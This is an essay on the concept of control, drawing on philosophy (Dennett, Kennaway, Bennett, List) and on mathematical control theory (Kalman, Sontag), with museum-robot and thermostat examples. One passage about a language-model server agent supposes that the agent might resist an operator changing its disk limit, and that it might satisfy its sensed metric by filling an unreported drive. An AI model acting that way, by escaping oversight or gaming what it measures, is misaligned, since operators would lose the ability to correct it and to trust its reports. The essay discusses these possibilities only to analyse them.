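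Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, argues that a high success rate isn't enough to show that someone exercised an ability, because small risks add up. A translator with only a small risk of error in each sentence may still be lucky to get through the whole text without one. If Ada needs 20 reports for a yearbook, and each independently has a 95% chance of being the right length, all 20 will be right only about 36% of the time. Kikkert requires success in all the situations most similar to the actual one, and measures local control by how different a situation has to be before the agent fails. This standard suits translators and acrobats, but it may be too strict for an assistant that chooses its words partly at random, because there could always be a very similar situation in which it fails.

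### Effectiveness, fineness and extent

The philosopher Stephen Kearns proposes a simpler definition in his poster *Control*. An agent controls a state of affairs to degree N if and only if her pro-attitudes (her intentions, desires and so on) cause it non-deviantly and make it probable to degree N. Kearns also uses the example of a tightrope walker to distinguish three ways control over an object comes in degrees. The walker is effective because he reliably does what he means to do. He has fine control because he can make small, precise movements. His control is extensive because he controls many states of affairs concerning his body and the rope.

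Ada is much more effective than Ben over the 100 requests. Her control might still be fairly coarse, if she can get 500 words instead of 600 but can't get 500 instead of 510. Its extent might also be small, if she can determine only the length of a report. If Ben, who is bad at controlling length, can reliably determine the report's tone, headings and reading difficulty, it isn't clear who has more control over the assistant. Shepherd would not expect an answer, since he doubts that talk of someone's total control refers to anything precise.

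The meaning of "make probable" is unclear, and Kearns lists it among his open questions. Suppose the assistant writes 500 words 95% of the time, whatever length anyone asks for. When Ada wants a 500-word report, she very probably gets one, but she has no more influence on its length than the contented spectator has on the weather on a dry Saturday. The definition should therefore require that wanting 500 words makes a 500-word report more probable than wanting some other length would.

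Shepherd's rate could mislead in the same way, since it measures success at one intention at a time. To find out whether Ada controls the length, we also have to count how often she gets 1,000 words when she wants 1,000.

### Is this the normal range again?

Dennett's definition left open which states of a system are in its normal range. Shepherd's account leaves open which circumstances to count, and he considers a set of them well selected if it gives an interesting measure of the agent's control. A critic could fairly say that he has only moved the problem from choosing states to choosing circumstances. A company claiming control of its assistant would now have to count awkward outputs, but it could still leave out awkward requests.

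The best reply is that a claim can be relative and still precise. Unlike the vague "Ada controls the length", the claim "Ada succeeds in 95 of these 100 requests" is one the company and its critics can agree on, even if they disagree about whether those were the right requests. This reply works less well for the exercise of control, because Shepherd's second condition still requires behaviour within a normal range, and he doesn't say how often a result must occur to count as normal.

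Kikkert proposes counting only circumstances that are at least as normal as the actual one for performing the task in question. When we ask whether a woman exercised her ability to swim a mile in very cold water, it doesn't matter that she would have failed if there had also been enormous waves. By this rule, if Ben's task was to get a 500-word report, the English requests count and his success today was probably luck. If his task was to get a 500-word report in French, his success probably wasn't luck, because the English requests don't count.

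People usually have reasons for describing a task one way rather than another. An employer who needs reports in both languages should count both, in the proportions she needs.

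## Controllers that have no desires

Dennett's definition requires a controller to want something, which makes it hard to say what a thermostat does. Each of these claims looks true on its own:

1. A controls something only if A wants it to be in some state.
2. A thermostat doesn't want anything.
3. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room.

They can't all be true, because the first two imply that the thermostat controls nothing. One could reject the second claim by using a looser definition of wanting, or reject the first by replacing the want with something else. One could reject the third and say that whoever set the thermostat controls the temperature. Or perhaps "controls" means different things in the first and third claims. The choice also affects what we should say about AI systems, since people disagree about whether those systems want anything.

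### Desires as a way of talking

Dennett would reject the second claim. He allows that wants need not be human states, and he recommends the "intentional stance", which means explaining and predicting a thing's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) reports that, under this stance, a thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it.

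Bennett accepts that the analogy with animal behavior is real, but he thinks that talk of desires needs a justification, because a chemical explanation of an animal's movements would be deeper and more precise. One could answer that chemistry can't explain some of the movements, that we often don't know the chemistry, or that we may describe things however we like. Nobody now believes the first. Bennett finds traces of the other two in Dennett, and neither is satisfactory. If ignorance of the mechanism were enough, whether a thermostat wanted anything would depend on whether its owner knew how it worked.

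Bennett's own answer is that desires sometimes reveal a pattern we would miss by looking only at the chemistry. A hunting animal may run, dig, climb or keep still in response to different sights, smells and sounds. In each case the animal had evidence that it could get food that way, but no single chemical process is common to all the cases. Knowing the animal's desire also lets us predict, for example, that it will go after a particular rabbit somehow.

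This leads to what Bennett calls the unity condition. A system genuinely has beliefs and desires only if some class of its responses fits one account of the form "it did what it thought would get it G" and doesn't fit any one mechanistic generalization. A thermostat fails this condition because, as Bennett points out in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, we can replace "it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees" with "its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70", which covers all the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. A chameleon that catches flies with its tongue would also fail if one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement.

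The condition comes in degrees, and a pattern of behaviour that relies on thousands of mechanisms satisfies it better than one that relies on five. It depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone has found one. Christopher Peacocke objects that the condition would deny desires to a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett replies that little is lost by denying desires to such a creature if one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement. If the creature makes the same movement in response to many different clues, it satisfies the condition.

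Bennett seems right about when desires help to explain behaviour, but his condition would be a poor test of control. Suppose two thermostats keep identical rooms at 68 degrees equally well. One has a single switch, while the other reads a dozen kinds of sensor and runs the furnace, opens vents or lowers blinds, depending on the weather. There is more reason to say that the second wants the room at 68 degrees, but it doesn't control the temperature any better than the first. This suggests giving up the claim that a controller has to want something.

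### Reference values

Kennaway, who answered tsvibt's post with the example of the avalanche, defines control without referring to desires. Under this definition, to control something is to keep some measurable property of it at or near a reference value despite other influences that would change it. For a thermostat, these influences include changes in the number of people in the room, as Marken notes in *Living Control Systems*.

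Kennaway lists five things that control requires and leaves the reader to find them in a thermostat. We can also look for them in the ice that splits a rock, and in a slateworker who uses ice to split slabs into tiles.

| What control requires | Thermostat | Ice | Slateworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable | room temperature | width of the crack, perhaps | thickness of the sheets |
| A means of sensing it | thermometer | none | looking at the slab |
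| A reference value | 68 degrees | none | thin enough for a roof |
| Actions that affect it | switching the furnace on or off | expanding | wetting the slab, leaving it out, bringing it in |
| A rule that picks actions to reduce the difference | on at 66, off at 70 | none | leave it out until the sheets are thin enough |

The ice affects the crack but has no target width, so it doesn't control the rock. The worker has all five, though a worker who put a slab outside and never looked at it again would lack the second.

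Kennaway's idea comes from the work of William T. Powers, a physicist and engineer who applied control theory to behaviour. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, illustrates his theory with a car's cruise control. The device subtracts the measured speed from the speed the driver has set. If she has set 65 miles per hour and the car is doing 70, the difference is −5, and the device cuts the fuel until the difference is close to zero. It can't detect hills, headwinds or a trailer, but it compensates for them because they affect the speed.

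A device of this kind therefore controls what it senses, not what it does. The fuel supply changes with the hills, so nobody could predict it from the setting. If the speedometer read five miles per hour too low, the device would hold the reading at 65 while the car went 70.

The Psychologist describes a test for finding out what a system controls. An experimenter changes the variable that the system might be controlling and looks for actions that counteract the change. If someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat runs the furnace for longer. If someone carries the wet slab indoors, the slateworker takes it out again, but the water does nothing to counteract the move. The test isn't conclusive by itself, because a marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom after every push, although it has no sensor and no reference value.

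The room also affects the thermostat but doesn't control it. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Powers' Definition of Control*, this asymmetry arises in Powers's scheme because one variable is much larger than another, and there is no sharp line between control and other cases.

Suppose a device detects which room the museum robot is in, presses the left button if it is in the Gallery or the Cellar, and presses the right button if it is in the Hall. This brings the robot to the Shop from every room except the Archive, and brings it back if a visitor carries it to the Gallery. By Kennaway's definition, the device controls where the robot is, and its reference value is the Shop. A timer that pressed left and then right every hour would not control the robot's location, because it would press the same buttons wherever the robot was.

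Kennaway's definition of control requires feedback. Gentry gives the example of an ordinary toaster, which cooks until its timer goes off, however dark the bread is, so by this definition it controls nothing. The definition also rules out the curator who shuts her eyes and correctly sends the robot from the Hall to the Archive, so it seems too strict.

Kennaway's definition is weaker than Dennett's in another respect, because it requires only that a controller can hold a variable at one value, not that it can choose among several. A thermostat with its dial glued at 68 degrees meets this requirement as well as any other thermostat does, though it couldn't hold the room at 72. A person with a working thermostat can both choose a temperature and keep the room at it.

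An operator usually sets the reference values of an engineered device. A driver has no dial for someone else to set, and she may ignore a speed limit or slow down just to annoy her passenger. Powers says that our goals come from inside us, and Kennaway adds that higher-level control systems set the reference values of lower-level ones. tsvibt accepts the definition as a notion of control but doubts that it explains what directs a mind, since nobody can yet look at a mind and point to its reference values. This objection seems fair for minds, but it doesn't affect thermostats, whose reference value is on the dial.

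### Fixed rules and suitable means

Winning's *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* draws a distinction, for another purpose, which suggests that the three original claims might not conflict. Closed-ended control follows a fixed relation between inputs and outputs that could be fully specified. Open-ended control means choosing a way to intervene because it suits the circumstances, which are too varied to list. Winning thinks we usually mean open-ended control when we ask whether a person is in control of something. For example, in a house with a broken window, a thermostat runs the furnace all night, while a person who wanted the house warm might board up the window.

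Winning asks whether a biologist who says that one part of a cell controls another can still be giving a mechanistic explanation. The bacterium *E. coli* becomes less sensitive to changes in the concentration of a chemical as the background concentration rises. A biologist could say that some part of the cell finds the best sensitivity for the conditions, or that it adjusts the sensitivity by a fixed rule that happens to give close to the best sensitivity. Only the second explanation is mechanistic, because no bacterium can consider what would be best. Similarly, a thermostat tends to move the temperature towards its setting, but the idea that the temperature *should* be there doesn't help explain why it moves.

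Closed-ended control still has to differ from ordinary causation, since everything responds to something. Part of Winning's answer, borrowed from D. M. MacKay, is that a controlling signal has a large effect on another process while supplying little of the energy. A thermostat's switch controls a furnace this way, whereas freezing water itself supplies the force that splits a rock.

If the first claim is about open-ended control and the third is about closed-ended control, all three claims can be true. But open-ended control might not require desires either. Winning compares it to a rudimentary practical wisdom and says it doesn't necessarily involve cognition. Anyone defending the first claim would have to argue that choosing suitable means requires wanting an end, which is plausible.

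### Crediting whoever set the dial

The remaining option is to deny that the thermostat controls anything. The person who set the dial wanted the room at 68 degrees, and the thermostat is her tool for getting it there.

Gentry gives two cases that help test this. In the first, Caroline is driving on a long, empty highway where the speed limit is 65 and the police often patrol. She turns on cruise control so she doesn't have to keep watching her speed. In the second, a sports photographer points a camera at a 100-metre race, and the autofocus keeps the runners sharp. In less than a second, it splits the incoming light into two images, calculates the offset between them, and sends a correction to the lens until they coincide.

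Gentry says that the photographer controls the autofocus by switching it on, and the autofocus controls the lens. The autofocus's goal derives from the photographer's. He intends to take clear photos, which requires focusing the lens, and he delegates that part of the task to the camera. Gentry adds that the photographer's expectations of the camera must be reasonable. A photographer who expects the camera to shoot fire at his enemies hasn't delegated anything, because the camera can't do that.

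As tsvibt points out, control isn't a fixed quantity that people divide up, so the photographer doesn't necessarily have less of it if the camera has some. For example, two people who throw rocks at a window at the same moment both cause it to break.

Caroline and her cruise control also have different abilities, and she could lose hers while the device keeps its own. Suppose every pedal and button in the car fails while the device is holding the speed at 65. It still holds that speed uphill and downhill, but Caroline can no longer choose another. If she alone had controlled the speed, nothing would control it now, even though the device is doing exactly what it did a minute ago.

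A controller can hold a setting that nobody chose, so we can't always attribute its control to an earlier decision about the setting, as we might attribute control of the speed to Caroline's. Suppose a book falls off a shelf in an empty house and knocks the thermostat's dial to 75 degrees. The thermostat then holds the house at 75, though nobody wanted that temperature. We could still trace the control back to the designers, who presumably wanted the thermostat to hold whatever temperature the dial showed.

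According to Bennett, Dennett similarly bases a machine's desires on what its owners want it for, and an animal's desires on what evolution selected its features for. Bennett objects that people attributed desires to animals for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. They judged by how the animal behaved and how it would behave in other environments. It seems best to judge control the same way. The thermostat responds to an open window just as it would have if a person had moved the dial.

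### An agent that runs a server

Suppose an operator puts a language-model agent in charge of a server and tells it to keep the disk less than 80% full. A program repeatedly sends the model information about the server and runs the commands the model writes.

By Kennaway's definition, the agent can control how full the disk is. It senses this by running a command that reports the figure. The instruction supplies the reference value, although this is a limit rather than an exact number, and the agent can act by compressing, moving or deleting files. The rule is whatever calculation the model uses to choose a command from this information. Kennaway says that the rule must always tend to reduce the difference between the sensed value and the reference value. That is a demanding requirement for a language model, so we might require only that the rule usually does this.

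The operator can test this by copying large junk files onto the disk and seeing whether the agent brings the figure back down. She should also check the disk herself, because a controller controls what it senses. If the command reported only one of the server's two drives, the agent could hold the reported figure at 75% by moving files to the unreported drive until it was full.

A short script that deleted the oldest log file whenever the disk reached 80% full would pass the same test, at least while there were logs left to delete. But the agent might do something nobody had listed, such as finding and stopping a faulty program that was writing thousands of log lines a minute. We would naturally explain this by saying that stopping the program was appropriate, which treats the agent's control as open-ended.

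However, the model is also a fixed calculation that turns text into probabilities for the next piece of text. Winning allows closed-ended control to be partly random, provided nothing normative determines the probabilities. So the agent's control seems closed-ended when we describe the calculation and open-ended when we describe the agent's reasons. We may need the second description because the first is too long for anyone to use.

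The agent also has a better claim to desires than a thermostat, because it may respond in several ways to an alarm, a user's complaint or a line in a log. Although these inputs are all text, Bennett counts inputs as a single kind only if they are alike in themselves or differ in a few measurable ways. A complaint and an alarm may have little in common except that both are evidence of a full disk. Bennett also says that his condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artefacts.

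### Control over one's own actions

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) discusses a system's control over its own actions, which he calls causal control. This is one of his three conditions for free will. The other two are that the system acts on beliefs and desires, and that it has alternatives to choose from.

A person has causal control over an action if a mental state, such as an intention, makes the difference to whether she performs it. Suppose List raises his arm to vote in a committee. His intention to vote "yes" makes the difference if he wouldn't have raised his arm without it, and would have raised his arm in similar circumstances if he had the same intention. A precise description of his neurons would be too detailed to explain the action this way, because he would still have raised his arm if a few neurons had fired differently.

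List asks whether the details of an AI system's algorithm always explain its actions best, or whether its goals and representations of the world sometimes explain them better. If they sometimes do, the system can have causal control. He defines desires broadly, as representations of a state to achieve or rankings of such states, and he thinks there are good reasons to attribute them to many AI systems. He doesn't try to settle whether any current system has free will.

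Suppose the server agent deletes some old logs, and we say it did so because its goal was to keep the disk below 80% full. List's account requires that the agent wouldn't have deleted the logs without that goal, and that with the goal it would also have deleted them in similar circumstances, such as on a server with a different name. List discusses the worry that language models respond inconsistently to different prompts. An agent that deleted logs when the instruction mentioned a "disk" but not when it mentioned a "drive" would have trouble meeting the second requirement.

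If the operator changes 80% to 95% in her instruction and the agent stops deleting logs, we learn that her words affect what it does, which is evidence that she controls it. To show that the agent itself has causal control, we would also have to show that a goal of its own helps to explain the change.

An agent can also have causal control over its commands without controlling the server. If it lacks permission to delete files, it might write exactly the commands that suit its goals while the disk fills up. The script presumably has no goals in List's sense, but it controls the disk as long as there are logs to delete.

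### A committee without a settled want

A group of people may have no desires even if every member has many. Gentry discusses Robert Wilson's proposal that people can constitute a group agent, such as a board of directors, when they and the group perform exactly the same actions. If a corporation buys a competitor, the people who arrange the purchase are also buying it together. Gentry borrows this idea without endorsing it. We might be able to use it to work out when a group acts, but not what the group wants.

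Suppose a committee of three decides by majority vote where the museum robot should go, and its members rank the rooms as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curator | Gallery | Hall | Shop |
| Guard | Hall | Shop | Gallery |
| Shopkeeper | Shop | Gallery | Hall |

Two of them prefer the Gallery to the Hall, two prefer the Hall to the Shop, and two prefer the Shop to the Gallery. Wherever the robot is, a majority would rather have it in one of the other rooms. If they vote after each move, the robot goes from the Hall to the Gallery, to the Shop, and back to the Hall, and it repeats this cycle for as long as they keep voting.

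If we count each vote as a want, the committee always gets what it wants, so it seems to control the robot. On the free-choice reading of Dennett's definition, the committee controls the robot's movements among these rooms because it could send the robot to any of them if it settled on one. By Kennaway's definition, the committee doesn't control where the robot is, because it has no reference value. If a visitor moved the robot from the Gallery to the Hall, the committee would vote to send it back, but if he moved it to the Shop, the committee would send it on to the Hall.

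Now suppose the committee meets only once, and a chair without a vote decides the order of business. The members vote between two rooms, and then between the winner and the third. If they start with the Hall and the Gallery, the Gallery wins but then loses to the Shop. If they start with the Gallery and the Shop, the robot ends up in the Hall. If they start with the Hall and the Shop, it ends up in the Gallery. As long as the members vote according to their preferences, the chair can send the robot to whichever of the three rooms she wants. She controls it by Dennett's definition, although the committee makes every decision.

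### What depends on the agent's desires

Two engineers might disagree about whether the server agent wants to keep the disk below 80% or wants nothing at all. They can still agree about the junk files, and so about whether the agent controls the disk in Kennaway's sense. They can agree about whether the operator controls the disk through the agent, because that depends on what she wants and whether the agent gets it done. They can also agree about which states the agent's commands could bring the server into.

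If the two engineers take "wants" literally, they will disagree about whether the agent itself controls the server by Dennett's definition. They will also disagree about whether it has causal control in List's sense. tsvibt distinguishes giving a system a goal from giving it a criterion to apply, as when someone sets a thermostat, which has no goals. The first engineer will say that the operator gave the agent a goal, and the second will say that the operator gave it only a criterion.

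The agent's desires could also affect how well the operator can control it. tsvibt suggests that an ambitious system is harder to control, because escaping control is more likely to serve its goals. A thermostat, by contrast, never resists when someone changes its setting. The engineers could test for resistance without first agreeing about desires, by changing the limit from 80% to 95% and seeing whether the agent changes it back.

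## Reachable states and controllability in control theory

The two engineers who disagree about the server agent's desires can still agree about which states its commands could put the server in. Control theorists define controllability in terms of such states, without referring to desires. Sontag's *Mathematical Control Theory* (1998) describes controlling an object, on its first page, as influencing the object's behaviour to achieve a desired goal, but later defines a controllable system using only states and inputs. For any two states, some sequence of inputs must take the system from one to the other.

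Gilbert (1963) quotes an older wording by the engineer Rudolf Kalman, in which some control action can transfer any initial state to "any desired state" in a finite time. The word "desired" makes no difference, because someone might desire any state, so the system has to be able to reach every one. In Dennett's terms, this is the free-choice reading with every state in the normal range.

Leaving out desires suited Kalman's purpose in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), which was to find out which intrinsic properties of a machine determine how far anyone can control it. The museum robot's intrinsic properties can't depend on who holds the remote control or where she wants the robot to be.

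### Reachable sets

A state is reachable from a starting state if some sequence of allowed inputs takes the system there. Sontag writes *R*(*x*) for the set of all states reachable from *x*, and *R*<sub>*T*</sub>(*x*) for those reachable after exactly time *T*. We can compute these sets for the museum robot by counting time in button presses. To find the rooms reachable after *T* + 1 presses, we try every button in each room reachable after *T* presses and list where the robot goes.

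| Start | 1 press | 2 presses | 3 presses | 4 presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Gallery, Shop | Hall, Shop, Archive | all but the Cellar | all but the Cellar |
| Gallery | Hall, Archive | Gallery, Shop, Archive | Hall, Shop, Archive | all but the Cellar |
| Shop | Hall, Shop | Hall, Gallery, Shop | all but the Cellar | all but the Cellar |
| Archive | Archive | Archive | Archive | Archive |
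| Cellar | Hall, Cellar | all but the Archive | all five | all five |

More time doesn't always let the robot reach more rooms. It can get from the Hall to the Gallery in one press but not in exactly two, because the second press moves it on. From the Shop, the set of reachable rooms never loses a room as the number of presses increases, because the right button leaves the robot in the Shop and the curator can use up spare presses that way. Sontag calls a state an equilibrium state if some constant input keeps the system in it, and he proves that the set reachable from such a state never loses a member as time increases.

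We can also be sure that a room is out of reach after checking only routes of limited length. Sontag shows that in a system with *n* states, every reachable state can be reached within *n* − 1 steps. A longer route would visit some state twice, so we could shorten it by cutting out the loop. For five rooms, we therefore need to check only routes of up to four presses. The robot never needs more than three, the number required to get from the Shop to the Archive.

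### One irreversible state

Sontag calls a system controllable if *R*(*x*) contains every state, for every starting state *x*. The robot fails this condition because it can't get into the Cellar from any other room and can't get out of the Archive.

If the museum never needs the robot in the Cellar, we can drop that room from the list of targets. Dropping the Archive doesn't help in the same way, because as long as the robot might start there, no other room is reachable from every start. Even if we added buttons that took the robot directly between all the other rooms, it would not be controllable unless one of them worked in the Archive. A single irreversible state is enough to rule out controllability over all starts. *Classical controllability* has a simpler example, in which the state is a number that inputs can raise but never lower, so nothing takes it from 1 to 0.

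Most real machines have states like the Archive. A driver can wreck a car but can't repair it by moving the wheel or the pedals. To call any car controllable, an engineer has to leave wrecks out of the set of states. This is much like leaving them out of the car's normal range, so people who use control theory still have to choose what to exclude, but they also have to write that choice down.

Another option is to restrict both the starts and the targets. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies control theory to models that generate text and images. It formally defines a system as controllable on a set of outputs if there is some time at which the reachable set from every starting state is exactly that set. Suppose the robot may start in the Hall, the Gallery or the Shop, and the output is the room it is in. The robot is controllable on those three rooms and the Archive,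 because it can reach all four from each start in exactly four presses. Three presses are too few, because the robot can't get from the Gallery back to the Gallery in exactly three.

Taken literally, this definition implies that the robot isn't controllable on the Hall, the Gallery and the Shop alone, because it can also reach the Archive. That seems wrong, since an extra option shouldn't make the robot less controllable. A better definition requires only that every target be reachable, which is how Cheng and colleagues explain the idea informally.

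Controllability is also a stricter condition if every target must be reached in the same amount of time. Imagine a toy that moves between two rooms and has one button, which always sends it to the other room. It can get from either room to the other, so it is controllable by Sontag's basic definition. But it is always in its starting room after an even number of presses and in the other room after an odd number. If the button were pressed automatically every minute, the toy's owner couldn't choose where it was at noon. Sontag calls a system "controllable in time *T*" if it can get from any state to any other in exactly that time, and the toy doesn't qualify for any *T*.

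Since one bad starting state can decide the result, it may be more informative to count starting states. Cheng and colleagues accept a target if a large enough proportion of starting states can reach it. With the five rooms weighted equally, the robot can reach the Archive from 100% of starting states, the Hall, the Gallery or the Shop from 80%, and the Cellar from 20%. A threshold of 80% therefore accepts every room except the Cellar. The result also depends on the weights, so a company could make its robot look more controllable by assuming that it rarely starts in the Archive, even if robots tend to end up there.

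Kalman himself takes the desired state to be zero, an equilibrium state, to simplify the mathematics. He calls a machine "completely controllable" if, from every state, some input brings it to zero in a finite time. If we treat the Archive as the zero state, the robot is completely controllable, because every room leads there. So is the robot whose broken remote always sends it to the Archive. Sontag keeps the term "controllable" for the stronger property and notes that "null-controllability" is a more precise name for Kalman's. The two properties coincide for the linear systems that Kalman studied, where he also assumed that the motion was reversible, but they differ for a robot that can get stuck.

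### States and outputs

Someone who cares only about an output may not need to reach every state. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023), which applies control theory to prompting, defines a system as output controllable if every output is reachable from every starting state. Suppose the output is whether visitors can see the robot, and they can see it in the Hall, the Gallery and the Shop but not in the Archive or the Cellar. The curator can get either output from any room except the Archive. She can't send the robot to the Cellar from upstairs, but she can hide it in the Archive instead. Once it is there, she can't bring it back into view, so the robot isn't output controllable over all five starting rooms either.

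Kalman gives an example in which one input affects two identical units, and the output is their sum. The units could be two rooms that lose heat at the same rate and share one heating dial. The dial can set the sum of the two temperatures to any value, but it can't make one room warmer than the other. If one room starts out warmer, the difference shrinks at a rate the dial doesn't affect. An engineer who looked only at the sum would not notice that the dial can't control the difference.

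A system can also be controllable in its states but not in its outputs. This happens if no state produces one of the listed outputs. For example, the robot's control panel might have a light labelled "Roof" in a museum where the robot can never be on the roof.

### Kalman's test

We could list the robot's reachable rooms because there were only five. The state of an aircraft includes its altitude, which can take infinitely many values, so nobody can list them all. For linear systems, Kalman found a test that takes a few multiplications. In a linear system with discrete time steps, the state *x*(*t*) is a column of *n* numbers, and it changes by the rule

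*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*).

The matrix *A* describes how the state would change without any input, *u*(*t*) is the input at time *t*, and *B* describes how the input affects the state. If the system starts at zero, its state is *Bu*(0) after one step and *ABu*(0) + *Bu*(1) after two. After *n* steps, it is a combination of the columns of *B*, *AB*, …, *A*<sup>*n*−1</sup>*B*, with the inputs as coefficients. The system can therefore reach every state if and only if the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*<sup>*n*−1</sup>*B*] has rank *n*, meaning that *n* of its columns are linearly independent. Taking more steps doesn't make any more states reachable, because *A*<sup>*n*</sup> is a combination of lower powers of *A*.

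We only need to check which states the system can reach from zero. If it starts at another state *x*, it would move to *A*<sup>*n*</sup>*x* after *n* steps without any input, so the inputs only have to make up the difference between *A*<sup>*n*</sup>*x* and the target.

For example, let *A* = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and *B* = (0, 1), and let the two coordinates of the state be the position and velocity of a cart. Each step adds the velocity to the position and the input to the velocity. Here *AB* = (1, 1), which points in a different direction from *B*, so [*B*, *AB*] has rank 2 and the cart is controllable. To get from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the driver can use the inputs 3 and then −2. The first takes the cart to (0, 3), and the second takes it to (3, 1).

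Now let *B* = (1, 0), so that the input shifts the cart's position without changing its velocity. Then *AB* is also (1, 0), and the matrix has rank 1. From (0, 0), the driver can reach (3, 0) or (−50, 0) but not (3, 1), because the velocity stays at 0. Sontag shows that, with a suitable choice of coordinates, the state of any linear system that fails the test splits into a part that the inputs can control and a part that they can't influence. In Kalman's two rooms, the uncontrollable part is the difference in temperature.

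The same test works in continuous time, and a single input can often control several variables. In one of Sontag's examples, a motor pushes a cart with a pendulum balanced upright on top. For small angles, the motor's force controls the cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and rate of turn. In another, an aircraft's elevators (movable surfaces on its tail) control its altitude, the slope of its path, its pitch and its rate of pitching. Four variables don't need four inputs, provided the controller can wait for the effects of one input to work their way through the system. Dennett's remark that each degree of freedom in a robot's arm has to be controlled therefore doesn't imply that each one needs its own input.

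Sontag writes that controllability is far more difficult to describe exactly for nonlinear systems, and often the best available result is local. If a linear approximation near an equilibrium state is controllable, the system can move between any two states close enough to that equilibrium. The system may still be controllable there even when the approximation is not.

### Time, cost and limits on inputs

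According to Sontag, if a continuous-time linear system can reach a state from zero, it can do so in an arbitrarily short time. He adds that this can never happen in a physical system. It is possible in the mathematical model because the inputs have no size limit, and faster control generally requires larger inputs.

A common measure of control effort is the sum of the squared inputs, or the integral of the squared input in continuous time, which Sontag says is typically proportional to some measure of the energy used. He gives a formula for the input that minimises this effort. Suppose a driver has *T* seconds to move a cart one metre, starting and finishing at rest, and the input is the cart's acceleration. The formula gives a minimum effort of 12/*T*³, which is 12 for one second, 96 for half a second and 12,000 for a tenth of a second.

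Taking more time reduces the effort in the discrete example too. The only pair of inputs that takes the cart from (0, 0) to (3, 1) in two steps is 3 followed by −2, which requires an effort of 9 + 4 = 13. In three steps, the driver could use 4/3, 1/3 and −2/3, which requires an effort of 7/3.

If every input must be between −1 and 1, two steps are no longer enough, because the position after two steps equals the first input. The driver can still reach the target in three steps with inputs of 1, 1 and −1, which take the cart to (0, 1), (1, 2) and then (3, 1). No other three inputs within the limit work. Reaching a position of 100 would take at least 15 steps. The cart can still reach every state under the limit, but some states take more steps.

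For other systems, a limit on inputs does put some states out of reach. Sontag's example is *dx*/*dt* = −*x* + *u*, where *u* stays between −1 and 1. We can think of *x* as how much warmer a house is than the air outside. The house loses heat faster as it gets warmer, so whenever *x* is above 1, the temperature falls even with the heating at full power (*u* = 1). No allowed input can therefore raise *x* from 0 to 2, even though the system passes Kalman's test.

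Limits on inputs can also make some states irreversible. In the linear model, the cart could recover from any tilt of the pendulum if the motor's force were unlimited, but with limited force there are states from which the pendulum will fall whatever the motor does. Sontag proves that bounded inputs can bring every state of a linear system back to zero only if no part of the system grows exponentially by itself, as the tilt does. Kalman had already described the states from which a system with growing parts can return to zero under bounded inputs. In the directions that grow, these states form a bounded region around zero.

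Even without a strict limit, control can require changes too large to be practical. Suppose the two heated rooms differ slightly, so that in an hour one keeps 90% of its extra warmth and the other keeps 91%. The shared dial raises or lowers both temperatures by the same number of degrees. The columns (1, 1) and (0.90, 0.91) are independent, so the rooms pass the test. But to make the first room one degree warmer than outside and leave the second at the outside temperature, the dial has to cool both rooms by 100 degrees and then, an hour later, heat them by 91. Sontag describes such systems as controllable, but not in a practical sense. He also notes that rounding errors can make an uncontrollable system look controllable to a computer. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that anyone could control the system, though failing it in an exact calculation proves that the linear model is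 uncontrollable.

One could include cost in the definition of controllability by counting only the states reachable within a budget. Bhargava and colleagues list minimum cost and minimum time among the questions that arise once controllability is defined. Which states are reachable within the budget depends on what each input costs. For example, if one input is ten times as expensive per unit as another, Sontag would weight its square 100 times as heavily.

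### Reaching a state, staying there and finding the input

A controllable system can reach every state but may not be able to stay there. The cart can reach (3, 1), where its position is 3 and its velocity is 1, but its next position is then 4 whatever the driver does. She can hold it only in states where its velocity is zero. She also can't make it follow any path she likes, because she can't change its position while keeping its velocity at zero.

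This makes controllability quite different from control in Kennaway's sense, which means keeping a variable near a reference value. The thermostat with the glued dial can hold only one temperature, whereas the driver of the cart can reach all its states but can't hold most of them. Parking requires both reaching a state and holding it. Because the cart passes Kalman's test, the driver can get it to the parking space with a velocity of zero, and she can then keep it there by setting the input to zero.

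The definition also requires only that a suitable input exist. Some sequence of turns will open a combination lock, so its reachable set is the same for the owner and for a thief who doesn't know the combination. Cheng and colleagues explicitly study only what is possible, not how to choose an input. This omission matters little for a linear system, because anyone who knows *A*, *B* and the present state can calculate an input that works, but for a lock, finding the input is nearly all of the difficulty. The definition also assumes that nothing outside the controller's choice, such as a gust of wind, affects the state.

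### When nobody is at the controls

Suppose the museum closes for good and leaves the robot in the Hall. Nobody presses the buttons on its remote control, and nobody wants it to be in any particular room. Its reachable sets stay the same because they depend only on the table of moves, so if the robot was controllable on four rooms from the Hall before the museum closed, it still is.

Dennett defines control as a relation between someone, A, and the thing controlled, so nobody controls the robot now, because there is no A to want anything. The robot is still controllable, because "controllable" describes what inputs would do to it, just as sugar in a sealed jar is still soluble.

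But we can't leave the controller out, because someone has to decide which inputs to allow. If the allowed inputs include a push of any size in any direction, the Moon is controllable. Nobody can give it such a push, so this seems a poor reason to call it controllable. Anyone who claims that a system is controllable should therefore state which inputs they assume, and those should be inputs that some possible controller could supply. The same applies to starting states and outputs. Cheng and colleagues warn that their results don't carry over when someone changes the inputs, the starting states or the way of measuring the output.

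Control theory requires every state to be reachable from every starting state, while Dennett's definition, on the free-choice reading, requires only that the states in the normal range be reachable from the present one. If a system meets the stricter requirement, A could control it in Dennett's sense, provided A can supply the inputs and work out which to use. The converse does not hold. For example, when the robot is in the Hall, the curator controls it over the four upstairs rooms, although the robot as a whole is not controllable.

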